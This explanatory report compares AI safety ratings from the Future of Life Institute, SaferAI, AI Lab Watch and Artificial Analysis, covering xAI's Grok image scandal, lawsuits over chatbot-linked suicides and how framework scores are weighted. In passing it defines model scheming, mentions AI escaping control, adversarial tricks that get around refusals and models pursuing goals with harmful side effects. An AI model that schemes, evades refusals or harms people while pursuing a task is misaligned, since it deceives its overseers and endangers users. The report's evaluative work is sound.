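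No court had ruled on these allegations when reviewers saw the evidence. The parents' suits also concern older versions of ChatGPT, while the benchmarks test the newest model, so a grade that uses both mixes the company's past conduct with its current product. This is reasonable for judging the company, because how it treated a known danger last year is some guide to how it will treat the next one. But the grade is less useful to a parent who wants to know whether today's ChatGPT is safe.

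Responsibility for a harm can also be unclear. Google DeepMind's entry includes the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming dependent on a chatbot made by Character.AI, according to his mother. She sued Google as well as Character.AI, alleging that Google was a "co-creator" that had contributed money, staff and technology. Google says that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models. The parties settled this suit and four similar ones in 2026, so the courts never decided whether Google was responsible. In another suit, a father alleges that Google's own chatbot, Gemini, drove his 36-year-old son to suicide. Google says that Gemini referred the man to a crisis hotline many times.

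Meta's entry has the firmest legal outcome. A New Mexico jury found that the company misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. But the verdict concerned Meta's platforms in general, so it is stronger evidence about how Meta treats children than about how safe its AI is. Before the trial, Meta asked the judge to bar any mention of AI chatbots.

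Unlike benchmarks, litigation can provide evidence of what a company knew. The Raines later amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct, citing OpenAI's policy documents. Court filings in the New Mexico case alleged that Mark Zuckerberg personally approved minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbot companions despite warnings from Meta's staff.

Some of the most telling evidence about OpenAI comes from outside the wrongful-death suits. Before an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, and the attacker opened another. The company at first defended its decision, then apologised and loosened its criteria for going to the police. If the reports are right, OpenAI's staff recognised the danger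 but the company chose the wrong response, a failure that no test of a model would reveal.

### Two Fs for different reasons

xAI's first F came from the Winter 2025 edition, for which the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 8 November 2025. The institute singled out the company's AIR-Bench result as exceptionally poor. Grok 4 refused only 40 per cent of the requests, the lowest share of the eight companies and down from 51 per cent for the model in the previous edition. On the part of the benchmark that includes child sexual abuse material, it refused 51 per cent, again the lowest. xAI also had no watermark and trained on people's posts on the social network X as well as on their chats with Grok.

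The image scandal followed around the start of January 2026. According to press reports in the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet, Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X over one 24-hour period, or some 160,000 in total. Researchers estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, or more than 200,000 a day, and that around 23,000 of the 3 million depicted children. The two daily figures are of the same order of magnitude, although they may not count exactly the same things.

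xAI's first response, on 4 January, was to warn users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 15 January the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Journalists then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. In March three teenagers filed a class action alleging that Grok had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material.

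The American government's response was mixed. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would go live inside the Pentagon's network. In March Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to demand details of xAI's access to classified systems, citing child sexual abuse material among Grok's outputs. A Pentagon official confirmed that the department had taken Grok on but was not yet using it.

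Meanwhile the benchmark scores had changed a great deal, as the next table shows. Google DeepMind's latest results are there for comparison.

| Benchmark | xAI, Summer 2025 | xAI, Winter 2025 | xAI, Summer 2026 | Google DeepMind, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | not used | 55.0 | 47.1 | 57.7 |
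| Current Harms grade | D+ | F | F | C |

By May 2026, xAI's newest model refused almost twice the share of AIR-Bench requests that Grok 4 had. xAI's result, which had stood out in Winter 2025, was no longer exceptional, but its grade was still an F. Commenting on the grade, reviewers cited the mass generation of abuse images and the use of Grok to "nudify" people, including minors.

A comparison with Google DeepMind clarifies the role of incidents. The two companies have the same scores on three benchmarks, and xAI does better on the fourth. Both keep their best models' weights private and train on ordinary users' chats. Yet xAI's domain score is at least 1.3 points lower. Watermarking probably explains part of the gap, since the panel praised Google DeepMind for it. Most of the rest must come from the incidents. Google DeepMind also faced lawsuits over deaths, but reviewers evidently gave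 far more weight to xAI's estimated 23,000 images of children and the subsequent fix that left the app open.

### What the benchmarks miss

None of the four benchmarks tests image generation or editing. A company's image tool could therefore cause enormous harm while its chatbot improved on all four. xAI's low AIR-Bench score in Winter 2025 was a warning that its safeguards were weak, but it did not indicate what would go wrong two months later or on what scale.

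The institute accepts the general point and advises readers to treat benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture". One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Others said that strong scores coexist with serious harms from products in use, and that passing these tests shows only basic functionality. In Winter 2025 a reviewer had already advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" because the tests are narrow and companies sometimes game them. On that view, the scores probably overstate safety.

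The institute created some of the gaps by choice. It now says the domain fails to capture harms including environmental damage, psychosis linked to AI and the concentration of power. But the first edition had an indicator for carbon offsets, and its reviewers criticised xAI for reportedly running data centres on gas turbines. The institute removed that indicator in the next edition.

### How averaging carried the F

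In Winter 2025 xAI came fourth of eight companies with an overall D, despite failing Current Harms. The overall score is an average of six domains, so one very low score cannot lower it much. Even a zero in Current Harms would have left xAI with an overall score of 1.08, still a D, though it would have dropped to sixth place.

A 2.20 in Information Sharing raised xAI's average, so openness about risk in effect made up for poor protection of users. The other five domains averaged 0.97, a D-. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, often spoke in public about extreme risks from AI, and the company had published its system prompt, the standing instructions that it gives Grok.

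By Summer 2026 xAI had fallen to seventh of nine companies, with an overall F. The domain scores do not support blaming the images for this fall. The institute published only letter grades for the 2026 domains, so the last column gives the drop in each domain's score as a range.

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Possible fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | 2.20 (C) | D | 0.91 to 1.20 |
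| Governance and Accountability | 1.20 (D) | F | 0.51 to 1.20 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.50 (D+) | D | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| Risk Assessment | 1.18 (D) | D- | 0.19 to 0.48 |
| Current Harms | 0.57 (F) | F | up to 0.57 |
| Existential Safety | 0.40 (F) | F | up to 0.40 |
| Overall | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | 0.52 |

The six domain scores fell by about 3.15 points in total. Current Harms could fall by at most 0.57 points, so it can account for no more than 18 per cent of the drop. Information Sharing accounts for at least 29 per cent. Reviewers in that domain complained that xAI was "largely silent on most policy questions" and that its actions did not match what Musk said. xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey. In Risk Assessment, a reviewer found "gaping holes", including a lack of data on whether xAI's model could speed up AI research.

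xAI's score for Safety Frameworks fell by at least 0.21 points, even though reviewers in both editions judged the same document, dated 20 August 2025. The new panel may have been stricter, or the framework may have looked weaker beside those that rivals had updated in the meantime.

Reviewers gave Google DeepMind, which had benchmark scores similar to xAI's, a C for Current Harms. If the scandal had never happened and xAI had also received a C, its overall score would have been between 0.87 and 1.03. That is a D- or at best a D, and still lower than the 1.17 it had before the scandal.

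## SaferAI's ratings of catastrophic-risk frameworks

SaferAI rates a company by scoring the commitments in its published safety framework. Incidents, test results, research papers and the behaviour of products have no effect on the rating, so the Grok images could not have changed xAI's score. Companies without a published framework, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, get no score.

SaferAI most recently updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The main scores below come from SaferAI's earlier study of twelve companies. SaferAI finished assessing those companies before Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so some scores describe documents no longer in force.

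### What SaferAI scores

SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in established high-risk industries. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company decides which risks to include, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model has become too dangerous. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, including protection of model weights from theft, and whether the company keeps checking that they work. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and what the company tells outsiders.

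Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion requires a company to state the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths or a description of an outcome it must prevent. Meta scored 75 per cent on this criterion because it lists such outcomes, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50 per cent because it gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind, which refers to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining it, scored 10 per cent.

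SaferAI normally scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero means the company does not mention the subject, 50 per cent means it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100 per cent means it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks it takes more precision to distinguish no mention from a passing mention than to distinguish two middling answers.

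SaferAI's descriptions of these steps refer to implementation as well as information. Semafor therefore said in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) that a score of 100 per cent meant measures "were implemented in an exemplary fashion". But SaferAI sees only the document, so even a perfect score would not show that the company had kept the promises in it.

A company that writes "we may" scores lower than one that writes "we will", since "we may" is not a commitment it can break. A framework is useful partly because it sets a company's response before a danger appears, so staff, regulators and the public can later check whether the company kept its word.

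SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score for checking its safeguards because the company made a commitment vaguer. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised to update its safety cases (its arguments that a model is safe enough to release) through adversarial testing and new analysis of threats. In version 3.0, it wrote only that it may update them if monitoring makes this necessary. On some criteria, a company can make up for vague wording by agreeing to an outside audit, because an auditor can check what the company actually does.

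### From one criterion to the total

Unlike the Index's reviewers, SaferAI publishes its weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a table of SaferAI's July 2025 scores for five companies, lists the weights for part of the first dimension. With these, a reader can trace how a single criterion contributes to each level of the rating.

SaferAI assesses whether a company justifies leaving some risks out of its framework. OpenAI says it tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. But it does not explain why the risks it leaves out fail these conditions, and SaferAI gave it 10 per cent on this criterion.

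| Level | OpenAI's score, July 2025 | Weight in the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying exclusions | 10% | 50% |
| Classifying known risks | 30% | 40% |
| Risk identification | 27% | 25% |
| Overall | 33% | |

The other half of "classifying known risks" is how well the company covers the risks described in the research literature. OpenAI scored 50 per cent on this half and 10 per cent on the first, for an average of 30 per cent. With a weight of 40 per cent, that average contributes 12 of the 27 points for risk identification. The search for unknown risks has a weight of 20 per cent, and OpenAI's score of 3 per cent adds 0.6 points. Risk modelling, the step-by-step analysis of how a danger could turn into harm, has the remaining 40 per cent and contributes about 14 points.

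Justifying exclusions therefore has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5 per cent of the overall score. It added half a point to OpenAI's overall score, out of a possible five. The average weight across the 65 criteria is about 1.5 per cent, so this one counts for more than three times the average. Whether outside testers have the expertise to find unknown hazards counts for only about 0.5 per cent.

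Finally, SaferAI averages the scores for the four dimensions, weighting them equally. In the twelve-company study, Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent. The average is 34.25, which SaferAI reports as 34 per cent.

### Results for twelve companies

All twelve companies published frameworks after promising to do so at the 2024 summit in Seoul. They include the five American and British developers in the Index, the Emirati AI company G42, the Canadian developer Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models.

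| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
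| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and that lead depends on how much weight each dimension gets. OpenAI scored higher on identification and analysis, while Anthropic scored higher on treatment and governance. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19 per cent of the total instead of 25 and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. Meta also leads Google DeepMind by one point, which reverses their order in the Index.

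xAI matches Google DeepMind on the first two dimensions but has the lowest treatment score of all. It describes in five steps how someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which SaferAI considers the best risk model in any of the frameworks. On protecting its own models from theft, however, xAI wrote little more than that it had adopted appropriate security standards, and scored zero. Google DeepMind's weak point is governance. Where version 2.0 of its framework named three councils that review safety decisions, version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".

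All the frameworks contain few numbers. OpenAI's framework gives one for AI that improves AI, which is a leap between model generations in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company specified how well its safeguards against misuse must work, for example by promising that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to bypass them would succeed. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside testers report.

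The bottom row of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting commitments that others have already made.

The potential gain varies by dimension. In governance, the median is 55 points below the best practice. SaferAI suggests that companies have failed to adopt known methods, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. In analysis, the gap is only 22 points because even the best commitments are poor, and companies may need methods that nobody has developed yet.

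The 54 per cent figure may still overstate what a leading developer would accept. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. SaferAI notes that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them.

### Present harms and harmful manipulation

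SaferAI gives present harms no separate weight. A company that repeatedly leaked its users' conversations or generated abuse images would lose no points if its framework stayed the same.

Harmful manipulation is the closest SaferAI's ratings come to covering present harms. SaferAI expects a framework to cover four areas: manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes control. Google DeepMind was the only company in the study to cover all four. Anthropic also covers manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a second document that SaferAI left out because it found Anthropic's main policy more comprehensive. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of that document, Anthropic means AI that provides the infrastructure for a manipulation campaign, or that runs and adapts one by itself. This is a different kind of harm from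 a chatbot encouraging one teenager's suicide.

Covering the risks identified in the literature accounts for 5 per cent of SaferAI's overall score. If the four areas count equally towards that 5 per cent, manipulation accounts for a little over 1 per cent. It can also affect the score indirectly, since a company that includes manipulation should then define how much of that risk it will accept.

These risks differ from present harms more in scale than in subject. Meta's framework, for example, covers fraud, an everyday crime, once AI makes it damaging enough. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most powerful models, sets a much lower threshold of more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must all come from a single incident,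 so deaths that happen one at a time would not reach the threshold however many there were.

NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of only catastrophic ones, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Cohere explicitly left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, arguing that the methods for researching such dangers are not yet mature.

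Cohere came last, only partly because of the risks it chose to cover. Full marks for coverage would have added at most five points and lifted it to tenth place. It scored 5 per cent for analysis and 7 per cent for governance, which is poor whichever risks a company focuses on. However, it did better than any other company at ranking risks by likelihood and severity.

### Earlier scores and newer frameworks

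SaferAI's first edition, in October 2024, considered everything a company had published, including research papers and the reports released with models. SaferAI then limited its ratings to frameworks for three reasons. A framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a paper may describe something a company tried once. Large companies publish more, which could earn them credit for volume. And reports on models vary so much in detail, even within one company, that SaferAI could not compare them fairly.

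Anthropic illustrates the first reason. In 2022 it described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody has listed in advance. Three years later, its framework did not mention the practice, and SaferAI could not tell whether the company still did it. Anthropic gets no credit under the narrower rule.

Between October 2024 and July 2025, Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5, or 44 per cent, to 35 per cent, and Google DeepMind's also fell. Meta's rose from 14 to 22 per cent, as MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported, and xAI's rose from zero to 18 per cent. This pattern fits the change in evidence, since companies with a large body of published research lost credit for it, while Meta and xAI had published frameworks in the meantime.

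The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company also changed its framework, replacing the 2023 version two weeks after SaferAI's first ratings and making two more revisions before July 2025. Anthropic's score could therefore have fallen nine points because of the narrower evidence, the new text or both.

No company has come close to SaferAI's standard for a good result. *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, which presents the original rating system, reserved "strong" for grades above 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would still fall 26 points short.

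Several frameworks have changed since the twelve-company study. The Future of Life Institute lists new versions from Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all dated April 2026, while OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025. Some of the changes address SaferAI's criticisms. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for setting only one danger level for most risks, and the company has since added a lower level for some of them. Meta now uses benchmark results to decide whether a model poses a high risk of certain cyberattacks. Both companies would probably score higher on those criteria today, although a revision can also weaken commitments elsewhere.

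xAI's scores show how much a total can hide. Its overall score fell by only two points between July 2025 and the later study, from 18 to 16 per cent. Over the same period its score for risk identification rose from 5 to 22 per cent, which on its own would have added about four points. Its scores in the other three dimensions must therefore have fallen by roughly 25 points between them. In the August 2025 version xAI had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and had changed a promise to notify the police immediately into a statement that it may notify them.

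### Are written promises worth rating?

SaferAI's researchers accept that a company's promises may not match its practice. xAI's draft framework, for example, included thresholds for dangerous capabilities that the company dropped from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability. The researchers also concede that public ratings could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

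SaferAI tells companies whose practices are better than their frameworks that the practices it looks for are ones they ought to document publicly. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal claims, but SaferAI considers that exposure part of the accountability a framework should provide. On this view, a low score means the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management.

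SB 53 strengthens that reply, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own framework. Written promises now have some legal force, which is a good reason to read them closely. But the fines also give companies a reason to promise less, so a company's score could fall because it worded its framework more cautiously, even if it is no less careful with its models.

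The criteria also reward companies for having a process rather than for its quality. A company can earn points for setting a danger threshold too high to catch anything, or for hiring auditors without the necessary expertise. Amazon scored 74 per cent for its security measures, compared with 40 each for Anthropic and OpenAI, after filling nearly three pages with details such as its encryption standards. Those details make its commitments easier to check, but they do not show that Amazon's model weights are harder to steal. SaferAI says that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work, which it does not have.

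A weakness that one criterion misses sometimes lowers the score on another. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 per cent for having a Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the company's leaders can override. It gave OpenAI only 50 per cent on whether anyone can effectively challenge management, because the leaders can also decide without consulting the group.

Scoring also requires judgement, because the line between a subject that a company addresses "partially", worth 25 per cent, and one it addresses "moderately", worth 50, is not sharp. SaferAI had one researcher score the first three dimensions and another score governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasoning, with the passages behind each score, so that readers can identify exactly where they disagree.

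OpenAI's scores suggest how much the ratings depend on judgement. Its framework did not change between July 2025 and the later study, yet its score for risk identification rose from 27 to 32 per cent. SaferAI also raised its score for justifying exclusions, the criterion traced above, from 10 per cent to a higher figure. A five-point rise in one dimension adds 1.25 points to the total, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's total stayed at 33 per cent, so its other scores probably fell a little. Gaps of one or two points between companies therefore mean little, but the 13-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is large enough to be meaningful.

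SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI discloses this beside G42's score, and sceptics can check the published reasoning. But even if the scoring is fair, a company that gets help from its raters has an advantage over its rivals. For instance, G42 scored 90 per cent for its risk committee, while the next best company scored 25 per cent.

Removing G42 would have a limited effect on the other results. The remaining eleven companies would keep their order, and the median would still be 18 per cent. The best-practice figure of 54 per cent would fall somewhat, because it relies on G42's commitments for some criteria, including risk committees.

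People also disagree, more fundamentally, about what frameworks are for. A company may use its framework to work out, by trial and error, how to manage dangers that nobody has faced before. In that case, writing "may" can be an honest way to express uncertainty, and a rigid rule written too early could lead to bad decisions. SaferAI accepts that flexible wording suits this purpose and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But regulators and the public need a framework they can hold a company to, and for them flexible wording is a defect. SaferAI's total score measures how well a framework serves this second purpose.

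On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its framework and, among other changes, weakened its commitment to pause development. Its main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If that is right, a promise that binds only one company may achieve less than its score suggests. SaferAI did not rate the new version, but it credited Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length. Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear explanation, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

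## AI Lab Watch and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

SaferAI's ratings leave out most present harms because companies' frameworks seldom cover them. Zach Stein-Perlman deliberately left them out of AI Lab Watch, a website that rated seven companies only on what they were doing about extreme risks. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, includes requests about both present harms and extreme risks, but it rates models rather than companies, based only on which requests they refuse or answer. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, rates the AI products that children and teenagers use.

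### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman's rebuilt scorecard grouped its criteria into seven weighted categories. AI Lab Watch showed these scores on 13 July 2025, all in per cent:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
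| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A model schemes if it pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means protecting model weights and code from even the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Misuse prevention covered only catastrophic misuse, though its name suggests present harms. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to share information about incidents and risks but withhold some research on making models more capable, so a company could lose credit for being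 too open.

The weights reflect both how important a criterion was for safety at the time and how much it revealed about a company. An important practice that outsiders can hardly observe would therefore get less weight. The 12 per cent weight for extreme security may understate how much Stein-Perlman cared about it, since companies keep most of their security arrangements secret.

Risk assessment carried the most weight, at 27 per cent of the overall score. To do well, a company had to test whether its models had dangerous abilities, or how close they were to having them, run uplift experiments, and prepare ways of checking whether models would behave well when the stakes were high. Anthropic scored 44 per cent in this category, which gave it 11.9 points, more than two-fifths of its total. OpenAI's 32 per cent gave it 8.6 points, about half its total, and Google DeepMind's 29 per cent gave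 it 7.8. OpenAI still came third overall, behind Google DeepMind, mainly because Google DeepMind gained 2.7 points more for boosting safety research and 1.6 more for planning.

Scheming, misuse and extreme security together made up 45 per cent of the total weight, and no company scored above 12 per cent on any of them. Anthropic earned 2.4 of those 45 points. All three categories measured how well companies had prepared for models more dangerous than those they had, so a low score meant that a company was unready rather than that something had gone wrong.

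The choice of weights made little difference. If all seven categories counted equally, no company's total would change by more than about two points. Anthropic would score 26 per cent, Google DeepMind 20 and OpenAI 15, and the only change in ranking would be a tie between xAI and Meta. Anyone who thinks the totals were too low would therefore have to dispute the scores within the categories or the standards behind them.

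### What does 37 per cent mean?

Stein-Perlman had doubts about those scores too, writing "I don't feel great about the numbers" in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the rebuilt site, and describing the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute, and that there seemed to be no good way to play them down without losing what they conveyed.

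One of the site's designers defended the numerical scores as a kind of index to the site's huge amount of text. Visitors could use them to find the categories where companies differed most or scored unusually high or low, and start reading there.

Another reader liked the breakdown by company but thought it silly to give scores "based on guesswork". When others disagreed, the reader asked what scores of 100, 50 or 37 per cent would mean.

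A score of 100 is the easiest to interpret, since a company would presumably get it by doing everything on the list. OpenAI's July 2025 score of 37 per cent for boosting safety research is harder to interpret. That category covers doing research on extreme risks, publishing it, mentoring outside researchers and giving them deep access to models. OpenAI could have got 37 per cent by publishing a good deal and giving outsiders little access, or by doing a little of everything, and someone deciding what to ask of the company needs to know which. Visitors to the site could click on a cell to read the details, and Stein-Perlman told them "I endorse the words more than the numbers", adding that the weights and the scores on particular criteria were largely judgement calls.

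That seems a fair way to use the site, though it means accepting much of the reader's point. A percentage looks like a measurement, and people who quote a total of 27 per cent will rarely mention the judgement calls behind it. The large gaps are still informative. It would take a very odd reading of the evidence to put DeepSeek, at 1 per cent, level with Anthropic. The four-point gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI is much less reliable.

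Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025 but left open whether he might return to it or hand it to someone else. The last scores in the five most heavily weighted categories were within five points of July's. At the July weights, those changes would move any company's total by at most about 1.5 points.

The scores are out of date because they predate the Grok image scandal, Anthropic's decision to weaken its commitment to pause, and every model that the Summer 2026 edition of the Index covers. They are still useful as a record of what one well-informed observer thought companies should have been doing in 2025, and of how little of this the observer could find them doing.

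### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced its safety score in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The score measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on similar subjects. The company intends it to help people choose a model for a particular use.

The harmful requests concern offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis chose harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and industry partners advised it on which worried them most. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because the right response depends so much on context. It plans to add such subjects later.

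Like the Index, this score covers both present harms and catastrophic misuse, but it uses only one kind of evidence. Every item is a request that the model either refused or answered, so a rater does not have to weigh a lawsuit against a safety framework. The score does not yet cover loss of control or deception, though deception is listed for a future version.

The requests come from five evaluations. Four are Artificial Analysis's versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals.

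FORTRESS, the test behind the first of these, concerns national security and public safety. Scale AI, the data company that made it, gives an example in *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026). An analyst at a defence agency asks a model to summarise public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, which is ordinary work. The next request, presented as a training exercise, is for instructions on causing such an accident. A model that reacts only to the subject will either wrongly refuse the first request or wrongly answer the second.

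OR-Bench (the "OR" stands for over-refusal) includes harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that models tend to refuse, as well as toxic prompts that they should refuse. In the sample that Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes, a program counts refusals by looking for typical phrases, so it could miss refusals worded unusually. The lab keeps the full responses so that others can grade them again.

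### How refusals and answers make one score

Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because it considers the harms so serious. Unlike on AIR-Bench, a model cannot get full marks by refusing everything.

An average still lets a model offset a low score on one measure with a high score on another. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals counted for two-thirds of an ordinary weighted average. A model that refused 99 per cent of harmful requests and answered 70 per cent of harmless ones would score (2 × 99 + 70) / 3 = 89.3. A model that refused only 85 per cent of harmful requests but answered 98 per cent of harmless ones would also score 89.3, despite letting through fifteen times as many harmful requests. A hospital and a public website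 prone to hackers might reasonably want different models from this pair, and the combined score would not help them choose. Artificial Analysis also charts the refusal rate separately, which is the better figure for buyers worried mainly about misuse.

The main launch chart displays 26 of 56 models. Other charts show open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) separately and plot safety against the company's measure of intelligence. The launch results stay fixed in the original article, but a separate leaderboard changes as new models arrive, so anyone who quotes a score should give its date.

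Comparisons between open and closed models also need care. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but it runs open-weight models itself, without a separate filter for dangerous requests. It reasons that a determined attacker would do the same, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. This is a sensible way to estimate misuse, but it may understate how safe an open-weight model is for an ordinary customer who uses it with a filter.

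The launch article opens with a broader concern than the one the score addresses. It cites recent incidents in which models pursued a goal persistently and resourcefully, often with harmful side effects. A model can do that during an acceptable task, when there is no harmful request to refuse. Artificial Analysis has also postponed some subjects, including malicious use of software tools, so a high score is weak evidence about how a model will behave when it works on its own.

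Industry involvement is another reason for some caution. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both build models, helped develop the list of risks from which Artificial Analysis picked its subjects. Scale AI, which supported that list and makes FORTRESS, has trained NVIDIA's Nemotron models to be safer in four of the listed risk areas. This training may well have made the models safer, but a model trained by the maker of a test, on subjects close to the test's, could do better on that test than on dangerous requests that nobody foresaw.

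### Why it does not rate companies

A company's policies can raise this score only if they lead it to change a model or its filters. If Google DeepMind published a whistleblowing policy, for example, its models would still refuse the same requests. The same applies to a safety framework, an outside audit or a promise to pause development. A company could also dismiss its whole safety team without lowering the scores of the models it already sells.

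The index also scores each model separately. A developer with four models gets four scores, and averaging them would not produce a company safety rating. The average would give a little-used model the same weight as one that millions of people use, and it would not reflect who can overrule the safety staff. The Grok scandal shows how much a model's score can differ from an assessment of its developer's safety. Artificial Analysis has also left non-consensual sexual imagery for later, so the index would not have counted Grok's sexualised pictures of adults or xAI's slow response to them.

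The Artificial Analysis Safety Index is likely to be confused with the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Artificial Analysis shortens the name to "the Safety Index", and it launched the product less than five months after the latest edition of the institute's index. A headline saying that a developer "tops the Safety Index" could refer to either. If the winner is a named model, the ranking is almost certainly from Artificial Analysis, and a letter grade for a whole company comes from the institute.

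### Common Sense Media's risk ratings

A school choosing a chatbot for thirteen-year-olds would learn more from Common Sense Media than from a company's safety grade. Since 2024, the group has used human reviewers to evaluate AI products that children and teenagers use, including products for schools. Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* compares this approach to independent crash tests for cars.

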